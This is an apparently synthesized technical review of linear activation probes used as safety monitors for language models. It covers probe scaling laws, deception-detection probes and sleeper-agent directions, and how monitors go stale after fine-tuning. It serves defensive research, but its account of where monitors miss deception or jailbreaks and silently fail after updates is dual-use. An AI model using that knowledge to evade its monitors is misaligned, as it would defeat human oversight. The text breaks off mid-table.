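Herbst and colleagues compared the neurons inside experts with those in dense feed-forward blocks. A neuron here is one entry of the long vector that a block computes before its output, and each Mixtral expert has 14,336 of them. In a dense model, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so information about one concept is spread over many neurons. Sparse routing might reduce this mixing, because each expert processes only part of the text.

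To measure this, they limited how many neurons a probe could use. For each concept, they ranked the neurons by how much their average activation differed between tokens with and without the concept, then trained a linear probe on the top k neurons, with k ranging from 1 to 64. They repeated this for every layer, and for every expert in the mixture-of-experts models, and kept the best result. The comparison covered 12 models and 58 concepts.

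Probes on experts did better, and the gap was largest when the probes used a single neuron. Single-neuron probes on the best experts often had nearly perfect F1 scores, which combine the share of true cases found with the share of alarms that are correct. OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, also beat the dense OLMo-7B, which uses seven times as many. Mixtral did better than comparable dense models but worse than the sparser Qwen3-30B-A3B.

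The result is less useful for monitors than it sounds, because the concepts were parts of speech and features of LaTeX, computer code and ordinary text. None concerned danger, which may not correspond to a single neuron in any model. The comparison also favours mixture-of-experts models in one respect, because they supply many more candidates for the best probe, making it more likely that at least one fits a given concept well. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts to try, while a dense model has one block per layer.

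Herbst and colleagues studied each expert using only the tokens that the router had sent to it. This is reasonable for studying what an expert represents, but a monitor also has to handle the other tokens. If an expert processes 60% of the dangerous tokens and its probe catches 95% of those, the probe catches 57% of all dangerous tokens. It misses the rest mostly because it never receives them. The router has also partly separated the text before the probe runs, so some of the probe's apparent accuracy may come from the routing.

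Finally, the advantage shrank as the probes used more neurons. An ordinary monitor uses thousands of activation entries at once, so it does not need any single entry to represent a concept. Cleaner neurons could make it easier to understand why a monitor raised an alarm, but they are not a strong reason to expect fewer errors.

Herbst and colleagues also examined whole experts and found ones that specialize in narrow operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than in broad subjects such as biology. Ying and colleagues found that models usually use many experts together to complete a task. Neither study looked for an expert in dangerous content, but both findings are evidence against a single expert handling dangerous content of every kind.

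### Which size counts?

Larger dense models generally have lower probe error, so predicting a monitor's performance on a mixture-of-experts model requires knowing whether to use the model's total or active size. To address this, Wu and Wei ran their true-or-false task on the five mixture-of-experts models in an appendix to their October 2026 paper, using last-token probes and a million labelled examples. For two of the models, they could compare the probe error with the error predicted from dense models in the same family.

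| | Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | Gemma-4 26B-A4B |
|---|---|---|
| Measured probe error | 0.044 | 0.071 |
| Predicted for a dense model of the total size | 0.028 (34.7B) | 0.056 (25.8B) |
| Predicted for a dense model of the active size | 0.089 (3B) | 0.131 (4B) |
| Equivalent dense size, calculated here | about 13B | about 15B |

The last row assumes that both predictions for a model lie on one power law, E = A × N^(−α), where E is the probe error and N is the number of parameters in billions. For Qwen3.5, the two predictions give

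α = ln(0.089 / 0.028) / ln(34.7 / 3) ≈ 0.47

The size at which a dense model would have an error of 0.044 is then

N = 34.7 × (0.028 / 0.044)^(1/0.47) ≈ 13 billion

By this estimate, a probe on the 35B model performs about as well as one on a dense model with 13 billion parameters. That is more than four times the 35B model's active parameter count but well under half its total. The same calculation for Gemma-4 gives about 15 billion.

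The evidence that mixture-of-experts models do better than their active size suggests is stronger than the evidence that they do worse than their total size suggests. Qwen3.5's measured error is 0.045 below the prediction for its active size and 0.016 above the prediction for its total size, but the dense Qwen3.5 models deviate from their trend by up to 0.012. For Gemma-4, the gap to the total-size prediction is 0.015, and the dense models deviate by up to 0.018. The Qwen3.5 prediction for 34.7 billion parameters is an extrapolation, since the largest dense model used to fit the trend has 9 billion. A dense 27B Qwen3.5 model with post-training had an error of 0.036, slightly above the predicted 0.032. If the trend predicts too little error at large sizes, the mixture-of-experts model's true dense equivalent would be larger than 13 billion parameters.

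The other three models had no dense family for comparison. Nemotron-3 Nano had an error of 0.058, Nemotron-3.5 Lightning 0.070 and Kimi-Linear 0.092. All three use about 3 billion parameters per token, and Kimi-Linear had the highest error even though it has 48 billion parameters in total and the other two have 30 billion. Size alone therefore doesn't predict which model will have the lower error when the models come from different developers. All these results come from a single task, so the equivalent size could be different for jailbreaks or injected instructions.

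The hardware needed for a mixture-of-experts model depends on both its total parameter count, which determines memory use, and its active parameter count, which mainly determines computation. At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights of Qwen3.5 35B-A3B need about 69 GB, compared with 26 GB for a dense 13B model, but Qwen uses less than a quarter as many parameters for each token. A laboratory with enough memory could therefore record activations on a large dataset with much less computation than the dense model would need. A laboratory with a single 40 GB GPU could run the dense model at this precision, but would have to compress the mixture-of-experts model or keep part of it in slower memory.

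## How model size changes the monitor

Model size affects a monitor in four ways that determine whether a result from a small model carries over to a much larger one: it changes how easily a probe can detect the danger signal, how many labelled examples the probe needs, which layer works best, and how much compute the probe uses relative to the model. Probes on larger models usually get a clearer signal and need fewer labelled examples when the test data resemble the training data, but the evidence is more mixed when they do not.

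### Two scaling laws

Wu and Wei made the most systematic measurements. They trained probes on each of 20 dense base models (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), using between 32 and a million labels, and measured the probe error as 1 − AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

Public datasets were too easy for this purpose. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases had an AUC between 0.70 and 1.00 on 14 of them, and a probe on Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.90 on half of those 14 with just 32 labels. Wu and Wei therefore built six datasets from pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label.

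| Dataset | What differs within a pair |
|---|---|
| Truth | A factual statement has the right answer or a wrong one |
| Sycophancy | The assistant agrees with a user whose claim is true or false |
| Policy violation | The same content appears with a policy clause that it breaks or one that it does not |
| General harm | A request is harmful or has a harmless twin, such as printing fake banknotes or stage money |
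| Jailbreak | The same kind of request pair appears inside one of 261 jailbreak wrappers |
| Prompt injection | The same kind of request pair appears inside one of 65 emails, web pages, tool outputs and similar texts |

The last dataset's labels show whether the hidden request is harmful, while TaskTracker's show whether there is any injected instruction, so the two tasks are not directly comparable.

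Wu and Wei compared the last-token linear probe with an all-layer probe, which reads every layer at every token, smooths the token scores and takes the highest one. With many labels, the error levels off at a floor that depends on the model's size:

floor(N) = A × N^(−α)

Here N is the number of parameters in billions, A is the floor for a model with one billion parameters, and α determines how quickly the floor falls. The second law describes how the error approaches the floor as the number of labels D grows:

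error(N, D) = floor(N) + (0.5 − floor(N)) × B / (B + D × √N)

With no labels, the last fraction is 1 and the error is 0.5. The error is halfway from 0.5 to its floor when D = B/√N, so a model four times as large needs half as many labels to get halfway to its own floor. The next table gives the constants for the all-layer probe and the factor by which the floor changes when model size doubles.

| Family and task | A | α | Factor | B |
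|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, truth | 0.147 | 0.216 | 0.86 | 3,427 |
| Qwen3.5, truth | 0.133 | 0.405 | 0.76 | 404 |
| Gemma-4, truth | 0.145 | 0.335 | 0.79 | 1,252 |
| Ministral-3, truth | 0.107 | 0.104 | 0.93 | 1,449 |
| OLMo-3, truth | 0.152 | 0.174 | 0.89 | 2,848 |
| Qwen2.5, general harm | 0.054 | 0.412 | 0.75 | 112 |
| Qwen2.5, sycophancy | 0.115 | 0.411 | 0.75 | 1,326 |
| Qwen2.5, policy violation | 0.129 | 0.162 | 0.89 | 2,388 |
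| Qwen2.5, prompt injection | 0.093 | 0.189 | 0.88 | 111 |
| Qwen2.5, jailbreak | 0.172 | 0.207 | 0.87 | 2,135 |

The error fell with size in every combination of task and family, but at very different rates. The label law is also less exact than the size law. When Wu and Wei let the data choose the power of N instead of fixing it at ½, the truth task gave values from 0.11 for Ministral-3 to 0.64 for Qwen3.5. The last-token probe improves more gradually as labels are added, so its label law needs one more constant. (For a mixture-of-experts model, the right N lies somewhere between the active and total parameter counts.)

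### Predicting a larger model

Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32.76 billion parameters, shows how the laws work in practice. Wu and Wei fitted the size law to the five smaller Qwen2.5 models on the truth task, and it predicted a floor of 0.065 for the all-layer probe on the 32B model. With 10,000 labels and B = 3,427, the label law then gives

0.065 + 0.435 × 3,427 / (3,427 + 10,000 × 5.72) ≈ 0.090

This value of B comes from fitting all seven sizes, but fitting any five neighbouring sizes gives almost the same value. In the experiment, the error reached 0.10 at about 9,900 labels, so the prediction was too low by about 0.01.

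The same law is less reliable for deciding how many labels to collect. It predicts an error of 0.10 with about 6,800 labels, but the measured error with that many was 0.15. The curve is steep in this range, so a small mistake in its position causes a large mistake in the predicted error.

Wu and Wei repeated the test on the next larger model in every family that had enough sizes. With the most labels, 72% of 72 predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error, and 97% were within 0.05. Across all numbers of labels, only 47% were within 0.02. A margin of 0.02 is also large when the error itself is about 0.06.

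Neighbouring sizes often have similar errors, so some of this success is easy to achieve. Assuming that the next model would have the same error as the last one came within 25% of the measured error in 49% of cases, compared with 72% for the size law. The law's advantage was clearer over larger jumps in size. When Wu and Wei used the three smallest Qwen2.5 models to predict errors for the 32B and 72B models, 68% of the law's predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error, compared with 23% when they assumed no change.

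Wu and Wei also refitted the laws to the false negative rate at a 1% false positive rate, and the laws described most of the data about as well as before.

#### Base models and chat models

These constants come from base models, not from the chat models that deployed monitors read. Wu and Wei also tested the last-token probe on the chat versions of all seven Qwen2.5 models, on the truth task. The laws fitted to the base models overestimated the error in all 56 comparisons, by 0.084 on average. Refitting to the chat models gave a similar α (0.30, compared with 0.27 for the base models) but a much lower B (16, compared with 281). The chat models therefore needed far fewer labels to approach their floor.

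The form of the laws may carry over to chat models, though the constants do not. When Wu and Wei fitted the size law to the smaller chat models, all four predictions for the next size were within 0.02. They did not test the all-layer probe or the other five tasks on chat models, so a team that monitors a chat model should fit its own constants.

### Labels and readability

The table shows how many labels the all-layer probe needed to reach an error of 0.10 or an AUC of 0.90. A dash means that a million labels were not enough.

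| Task | 0.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 560,000 | 1,400 | 920 | 460 | 350 | 120 |
| Sycophancy | – | 2,800 | 3,000 | 2,100 | 1,100 | 780 |
| Prompt injection | – | 15,000 | 8,200 | 5,300 | 2,400 | 1,300 |
| Truth | – | – | – | 17,000 | 9,900 | 2,900 |
| Jailbreak | – | – | – | 96,000 | 29,000 | 20,000 |
| Policy violation | – | 410,000 | 220,000 | 150,000 | 110,000 | 88,000 |

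A failed probe on a small model is weak evidence that the method fails in general. On the truth task, a researcher with the 7B model would never have reached the target, while one with the 72B model would have reached it with 2,900 labels. Performance on the policy task improved much less with model size, possibly because the task's labels come from several sources and contain more mistakes.

Larger models need fewer labels, which is surprising because their probes have more weights to learn. In Qwen2.5, the last-token probe grows from 896 weights at 0.5B to 8,192 at 72B. A wider activation vector could make the classes easier to separate, and Wu and Wei's data fit the width of the vector about as well as the number of parameters. But width cannot be the whole explanation, because training evidently made the truth distinction easier to read in OLMo-3 7B, whose width never changes. Its error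 on the truth task fell from 0.286 after 10,000 training steps to 0.111 in the released base model.

The more complex probe also had less of an advantage on larger models. With a million labels, the all-layer probe's AUC on the truth task was 0.08 higher than the last-token probe's at 0.5B, but less than 0.005 higher at 32B and 72B. With few labels, the last-token probe was better at every size, by up to 0.28 on the 72B model.

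### The dispute over deception probes

The scaling laws describe results on tests that closely resemble the training data. Studies of deception have also tested probes under less familiar conditions, and their results conflict.

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had six models based on Qwen2.5 argue for right or wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, then trained linear probes on the last token to tell the honest arguments from the deceptive ones. Accuracy was at chance for the 1.5B models and between 70% and 80% for the ordinary 7B and 14B models. It exceeded 90% for a 7B model with extra reasoning training, so size was not the only influence. The small models were also worse at deceiving. An evaluation classed 66.5% of the 1.5B model's responses as deceptive, compared with 79.2% of the 14B model's. Boxo and colleagues filtered the arguments, but the probes for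 the small models may still have been trained on poorer examples.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that linear probes distinguished honest from false answers almost perfectly at every model size tested. Kumar used system prompts to instruct four instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. Probes on the last token of the answer had an AUC of at least 0.998.

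Kumar then asked the models to answer in eight styles, such as those of a pirate, a robot or a poet. The mean AUC of the same probes fell to 0.652 at 1B, 0.759 at 4B, 0.609 at 12B and 0.485 at 27B. On this evidence, the largest model had the most fragile monitor. Kumar attributes this to larger models following style instructions more faithfully, which removes the superficial cues that the probes had learned.

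In a second experiment, Kumar added answers in four of the styles to the training data and tested the probes on the other four. The first row of the table shows the average of the original results for those four test styles.

| Mean AUC on the four test styles | 4B | 27B |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no style training | 0.778 | 0.485 |
| Second experiment, no style training | 0.916 | 0.921 |
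| Second experiment, trained on four other styles | 0.979 | 0.983 |

Kumar concludes that narrow training data entirely explained the larger model's greater fragility. The middle row does not support this, because the gap between the two sizes had already disappeared before any training on styles. Kumar attributes the different baseline to switching the 27B probe from layer 27 to layer 34, but does not explain the similar jump at 4B. Varied training helped, reducing the share of wrongly ordered pairs at 27B from 7.9% to 1.7%. But most of the recovery from 0.485 came before that step, so the experiment is weak evidence that larger models are inherently harder to monitor.

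#### Detecting the instruction to lie

In Kumar's data, there is also a labelling problem at every model size: between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive may have been correct, because the model did not lie when instructed to. The probes scored these unverified cases about as highly as successful lies. On the 27B model, the AUC was 1.000 for successful lies and 0.998 for unverified ones, and on the 4B model it was 0.998 and 0.999.

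The probes therefore seem to detect that the model is working under a prompt to deceive, whether or not the answer is false. Such a probe could help flag a dangerous instruction, but it cannot check whether an answer is true. Training on varied styles does not resolve the ambiguity, because the probe may have learned a more reliable sign of the prompt. We would need a test without deceptive system prompts to tell whether the probe detects the prompt or the deception itself.

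Kumar found another effect of size that more style training might not fix. A probe trained on role-played deception had an AUC of 0.854 at 4B on MASK, a dataset in which the model's answer contradicts its apparent belief. At 27B, the AUC was 0.222, so the probe usually scored honest answers higher than deceptive ones. The choice of layer does not seem to explain such failures. Retraining the probes at the best layer for the new dataset lowered the AUC by an average of 0.048 at 12B and 0.028 at 27B across all transfers between Kumar's three datasets. A larger model may therefore represent each type of deception clearly, but not all in the same way.

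#### Tests on much larger models

Hollinsworth and colleagues studied larger models and used more realistic tests. They trained probes on their collection of conversations containing known falsehoods, then tested them on AI agents carrying out hidden side tasks. Across nine models, including Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3, every type of probe scored far lower on the smallest model of each family. Larger models were also less sensitive to the wording of the question the researchers inserted before reading the activations. Changing the question shifted the AUC by up to 0.33 on Qwen3.5-2B, but by at most 0.06 on the Qwen3.5 models from 9B upwards.

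This is better evidence about deployment than Kumar's style test, since the probes had to generalize from mostly artificial conversations to long agent tasks. The training set was also much more varied, with 28 kinds of data, which may be why probes on larger models were not more fragile. Performance was still improving with all 153,000 training examples, so a large model does not remove the need for data.

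A large model does not guarantee a good monitor. McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes probes ran on a 70-billion-parameter model and still missed more than half of the dangerous test cases at a 1% false positive rate.

### Why relative depth is the better guide

Layer numbers do not transfer well between models with different numbers of layers. Relative depth, the layer number divided by the total, is more comparable. In Wu and Wei's truth task, the best layer of Qwen2.5-3B was 27 of 36, or 75% of the way through. Qwen2.5-7B has only 28 layers, so layer 27 is its second to last. Its best layer was 19, or 68% of the way through.

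A plausible reason is that models of different depths do similar work in a similar order. Early layers process the words, middle layers combine information from the whole text, and late layers prepare the next token. In a deeper model, each stage can take up more layers. Boxo and colleagues also found the highest accuracy about two-thirds of the way through the model, which agrees with Wu and Wei's range of 64% to 80%.

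Relative depth is still only a starting point. In the task-drift study, for example, monitoring Llama-3 70B worked best at a much shallower relative depth. Kumar's estimates of the best depth were also very uncertain, with a range of 3% to 94% for Gemma 3 4B.

For a new model, it makes sense to test several depths instead of scaling one published layer number to the model's depth. Hollinsworth and colleagues used six layers spread evenly between 30% and 90% of depth, which in an 80-layer model means roughly layers 24, 34, 43, 53, 62 and 72. The choice may matter less in larger models. Using the last layer instead of the best one lowered the AUC of Wu and Wei's probe by 0.084 at 0.5B but by only 0.018 at 72B.

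### What the probe costs

As the model grows, a linear probe needs less compute relative to the model, because the number of parameters increases much faster than the hidden width. The next table compares the two types of probe on three Qwen2.5 models.

| | 0.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the last-token probe | 896 | 3,584 | 8,192 |
| Model parameters per probe weight | 550,000 | 2.1 million | 8.9 million |
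| Weights in the all-layer probe | 21,504 | 100,352 | 655,360 |
| Model parameters per probe weight | 23,000 | 76,000 | 111,000 |

Even the all-layer probe is tiny compared with the model, so saving compute is rarely a reason to choose the simpler probe.

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, tested what a more elaborate probe adds. They used WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts that includes many disguised attacks, and averaged the activations over all tokens of each prompt. Their results are F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms at one threshold:

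F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + false alarms + missed)

A monitor that catches four of five dangerous texts and raises one false alarm has an F1 of 8 / (8 + 1 + 1) = 0.80, or 80%. F1 depends on how common dangerous texts are. If there were ten times as many harmless texts, the same monitor would raise ten false alarms, and its F1 would fall to 42%. A score from a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to performance on real traffic, where dangerous requests are rare.

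On Gemma-3 27B, the linear probe has 5,377 parameters (5,376 weights and one offset) and an F1 of 88.03%. The polynomial probe also uses products of activation entries, so it can detect entries that signal danger only in combination. For each power from 2 to 5, it computes 64 weighted sums of the entries, raises them to that power and adds the weighted results to the linear score. It has about 1.4 million parameters, 257 times as many as the linear probe but only about one for every 20,000 in the model.

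| Model | Linear probe, F1 | Polynomial probe, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B, base | 83.24% | 84.48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70% | 88.05% |
| Gemma-3 27B, chat | 88.03% | 88.86% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, base | 85.53% | 85.57% |

The models differ in training as well as size, so the table does not isolate the effect of size. The gain from the polynomial was at most 1.35 percentage points. On prompts held out from the training collection, the linear probe on Gemma-3 scored 97.83%, almost ten points higher than on the separate test set. Better coverage of unfamiliar prompts could therefore help much more than a more complex classifier.

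Oldfield and colleagues' monitor can also stop early. It computes the linear part of its polynomial first and adds higher-order terms only if the score is uncertain. On Gemma-3, this often performed as well as the full polynomial while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe.

#### The cost of training

Running the probe takes little compute, but recording activations to train it requires running the whole model on each labelled text. Wu and Wei estimate the compute for this recording by multiplying the model's parameter count by the number of labels. By this measure, the 72B model needs slightly less compute than the 14B model to reach an error of 0.10 on the truth task, because it needs only about a sixth as many labels. On policy violations it needs almost three times as much compute, because the number of labels falls much less.

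This calculation leaves out the cost of labels, which can easily exceed the cost of computation. Suppose a text has 500 tokens, and a GPU performs 100 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Running the 72B model on the text then costs about 0.04 cents, assuming two operations per parameter per token. If a person charges 10 cents to label the text, the label costs 250 times as much, so a model that needs fewer labels is attractive even if it takes far more computation.

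Wu and Wei tested whether their laws could be used to choose between adding labels and moving to the next larger model, comparing the options only by the computation they required. They considered 45 cases in which one option required at least twice as much computation as the other. Using the laws led to the correct choice in 33 cases, compared with 26 for a simple rule of switching to the larger model once the current learning curve had flattened. The simple rule needs no fitted equations, so it is a reasonable choice for a team that has only one or two models to compare.

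### More labels, a richer probe or a larger test model

The product usually determines which model a team has to monitor. A larger test model is still useful for finding out whether a weak result comes from the small model or from the method. These steps put the cheaper experiments first:

1. Set a target false positive rate and build a test set with unfamiliar sources, varied writing styles and difficult harmless texts. Keep this set out of training.
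2. Train a last-token linear probe on about 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 labels, at several relative depths. Repeat each run with different random samples, because small training sets give unstable results.
3. If the error is still falling at the last step, collect more labels. If the probe works on familiar texts but fails on new ones, collect examples of the missing kinds, such as other styles or matched harmless texts.
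4. If the curve has flattened, try a probe that reads more tokens or layers. This is most promising for long conversations and agent tasks. On Kimi K3, Hollinsworth and colleagues raised the AUC from 0.89 to 0.98 by replacing averaged single-layer linear probes with probes that read many tokens and layers together. On the truth task, Wu and Wei's all-layer probe needed at least 10,000 labels to overtake the last-token probe.
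5. Leave a larger network on the same activation vector until last. Wu and Wei tried this on 13 models with a million labels, and the average AUC did not improve.
6. Train the same probe on at least three sizes from one family, with the same labels. The largest should have about ten times as many parameters as the smallest, because estimates of α from neighbouring Qwen2.5 models ranged from −0.08 to 0.57. If the error falls steadily with size, the small model is probably limiting the result. If it barely changes, check the labels and the task before paying for a larger model.
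7. Compare the remaining options using the team's own prices for labels and computation, then train and test the chosen probe on the exact chat model that it will monitor. A predicted AUC cannot supply the alarm threshold, which has to come from that model's own scores on harmless traffic.

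## Reusing a monitor after the model changes or on another model

Operators often compress a model to save memory, fine-tune it for a customer or replace it with a newer release, and each change can alter the activations that a probe reads. Training another probe means recording activations again and sometimes collecting new labels, so a team would usually prefer to keep its existing probe or move it to the new model.

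### Why a probe cannot simply be copied

A Mistral 7B probe has 4,096 weights, so it does not fit Phi-3 mini's 3,072-entry vectors. Equal width is not enough for a probe to transfer, because separately trained models start from different random weights and can represent the same information along different directions.

Suppose two models have activation vectors with two entries. Model A stores signs of danger in the first entry and model B stores them in the second. A probe with w = (1, 0) and no offset gives these scores:

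| Text | Activations in A | Score in A | Activations in B | Score in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | (2, 0.5) | 2 | (0.5, 2) | 0.5 |
| Harmless | (0, 0.5) | 0 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |

Model B separates the two texts as clearly as model A does, but the copied probe does not detect the difference. A matrix M with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) swaps the two entries, turning B's (0.5, 2) into (2, 0.5), and the probe's score is 2 again.

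Real maps mix thousands of entries and usually add an offset c, so that h_A ≈ M·h_B + c, where h_A and h_B are the two models' activations for the same text. Putting this into the probe's formula gives

w·(M·h_B + c) + b = (Mᵀw)·h_B + (w·c + b)

Here Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. The right-hand side is an ordinary linear probe on model B with weights Mᵀw, which in the example are (0, 1). Moving a Mistral probe to Phi-3 mini requires a 4,096 × 3,072 matrix, or about 12.6 million numbers. Multiplying Mᵀ by w leaves only 3,072 weights, so the transferred probe then needs no more computation than one trained directly on Phi-3 mini.

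The matrix maps activations from the new model to the old one, a direction that is easy to get backwards. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) contrasts this with a steering vector, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour and which needs a map from the old model to the new. The two rules give the same result if the map only rotates the space, but not if it also stretches it. Stretching is hard to avoid because activation scales differ greatly between models. At the layers Sadeghi and Becker studied, the average variance per entry within a class was about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B.

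### Updates to the same model

A compressed or fine-tuned model keeps its width and layer numbering, so the old probe still runs, but the probe may have become less accurate without any visible error. Duan calls such a monitor stale and measured how often monitors become stale after two common kinds of update.

Quantization stores a model's numbers at lower precision, for example 4 bits per weight instead of 16. Fine-tuning trains the model further. The cheap version known as LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

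W_new = W + B·A

With the rank of 16 that Duan used, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix instead of 16.8 million. An operator can compute B·A separately while serving the model or add it to W beforehand. QLoRA trains B and A on top of a quantized model.

Duan trained probes on the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B for four tasks: detecting harmful requests, personal data, high-stakes situations, and the unsafe prompts in XSTest, a dataset whose safe prompts also sound alarming. Duan calls the XSTest probe a refusal monitor, although its labels describe the prompts rather than the model's responses. Each probe used activations at the last prompt token from one of six layers and was trained on at most about 600 texts.

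Duan then applied the frozen probes to twelve kinds of updated model: five quantizations, three LoRA adapters (for general instructions, safety and privacy), merged versions of those three, and a QLoRA safety adapter. Three of the quantizations were available only for Qwen. The 2,520 tests come from just 21 updated models, each tested with four monitors, six layers and five training samples.

| Update | Tests | Median change in AUC | Lost at least 0.05 | Ended below 0.70 |
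|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, INT8 or NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization, GPTQ or AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization, W8A8 | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The contrast makes sense because quantization is meant to preserve a model's output, while fine-tuning is meant to change it. Merging made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the new weights rather than from how the operator serves them. QLoRA looks worst, but the comparison is uneven because its figure comes from the safety adapter alone, while the LoRA figures average three adapters.

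#### Which monitors failed

The next table covers all updates, including the quantizations. The last column gives the median change in the share of dangerous texts caught at a 1% false positive rate.

| Monitor | Median AUC before | Median change | Lost at least 0.05 | Change in share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | −6.7 points |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | −10.0 points |
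| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | −11.7 points |
| Refusal (XSTest) | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | −3.3 points |

Only 16 of the 840 quantization tests lost 0.05 or more, so the failures come almost entirely from fine-tuning. In the fine-tuning tests, more than 80% of the privacy probes lost that much, compared with at most 12% of the refusal probes. Duan suggests that the presence of a phone number or address is a narrow feature that fine-tuning can easily displace. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates retrained how the model handles personal data, which probably made the privacy result worse.

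AUC alone is not enough for a retest, as the high-stakes monitor shows. Its median AUC fell by only 0.014, but the share of dangerous cases it caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by almost 12 percentage points. This figure assumes that the operator resets the threshold to keep that rate. An update can shift all the scores without changing the AUC, so the old threshold may give a different false positive rate.

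Monitors that read the model's response may be even more fragile. In 12 additional tests, probes on the response lost 0.082 AUC, compared with 0.030 for probes on the prompt.

### Why the signal usually survives

A stale probe does not mean that the model has lost the information. Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 tests and measured the share of the loss that they recovered:

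recovery = (AUC of new probe − AUC of stale probe) / (original AUC − AUC of stale probe)

The median recovery was 0.981. For example, if the AUC had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85, a new probe with that recovery would reach about 0.948. A linear probe could still separate the classes, but the best direction had moved.

How much a change in direction affects a probe depends on the geometry of the activations. Tsatsos took probes from four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model from DeepSeek. DeepSeek distilled these reasoning models by fine-tuning on 800,000 examples curated with its larger R1 model. Between the base models and their successors, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35°.

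If nothing else changed, a probe along the old direction would keep cos 35° = 0.82 of the separation after the largest rotation. A separation of 2 standard deviations would shrink to 1.64, lowering the AUC only from 0.92 to 0.88. The transferred probes did better than this estimate on the distilled models, keeping between 0.88 and 0.98 of the separation, and their AUC on XSTest stayed within about 0.01 of its value on the base model. A probe's score depends only on an activation's component along w, so training can change activations substantially in other directions without affecting the score.

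Tsatsos also found that the size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUC, so measuring the angle cannot replace running the monitor on the test set.

The two studies agree where they overlap, though these results look more reassuring than Duan's. Tsatsos trained only on XSTest, also the basis of Duan's most stable monitor, and chose a good layer for each model, whereas Duan's totals include every layer tested. The safest reading is that some probes still work after even heavy fine-tuning, but a team cannot assume its own probe will.

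Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of example answers, may disturb probes less. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found cosine similarities of at least 0.9998 between activations before and after such training, where 1 means the same direction. After distillation, the similarities were 0.79 to 0.96. Tsatsos left the reinforcement-learning models out of the main study because they had changed too little to show whether a probe survives a change.

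### Realignment without labels

When a probe has gone stale, a team can leave it alone and correct the activations. It runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and the updated model and records both sets of activations at the monitored layer. It then fits a matrix R that converts the new ones back into the old coordinates, for example by minimising

Σ ‖R·h_new − h_old‖²

over all the prompts. The monitor computes w·(R·h_new) + b with its original weights and offset. One matrix serves every monitor on that layer, and nobody has to label anything.

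Duan tested realignment 216 times across three updates. In 105 tests, the probe was not stale enough to need repair. Realignment repaired the probe in all of the other 111, including 51 for the privacy monitor. That monitor's AUC was originally 0.855. It had fallen by 0.13 to 0.15, and realignment returned it to between 0.853 and 0.861. A random rotation, or a matrix fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts, made the probes worse, so the repair depends on a real correspondence between the two models.

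The perfect repair rate partly reflects a lenient standard. A probe counted as repaired if it recovered half of the lost AUC or rose above 0.70, so one that fell from 0.98 to 0.69 and came back to 0.71 would have passed. The near-complete recovery of the privacy monitor shows that many repairs were much better than the standard required. The result comes from only two models with at most about 7 billion parameters, and the 111 cases share a handful of updates, so they represent far fewer than 111 independent successes. The standard also uses only AUC, not the share caught at a strict threshold.

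Realignment may also fail for monitors that detect deception. All four of Duan's monitors detect a property of the prompt, and a request for a stolen password is harmful whichever model reads it. But a model can answer the same question honestly before an update and lie after it. Realignment uses the new activations to estimate what the old model would have computed, which could remove the change that a deception monitor should detect. Someone would have to test realignment on such a monitor before relying on it.

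### Moving a probe to a different model

Models built on the same base model have most of their coordinates in common. Tsatsos cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. The researchers' detection directions worked across sleeper agents built on the same base model, but not across base models. To reuse a direction on a different base model, a researcher needs a map like the one in the two-entry example.

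Such maps may work because independently trained language models seem to represent similar content, though in different coordinates and at different depths. In 2025, Bello and colleagues proposed a specific version of this idea, the Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis, in which an affine map (a matrix plus an offset) connects the activation spaces of different models. If they are right, a map fitted on ordinary text should also transfer concepts that nobody labelled.

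Three studies have tested this with probes. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used two tiny models from the same family. Sadeghi and Becker used three larger chat models from different developers. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) covered the most model pairs, using seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

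| Study | Models | Probe's task | Score of the transferred probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* | Pythia 70M to Pythia 160M | eight two-way text classifications | accuracy similar to a native probe |
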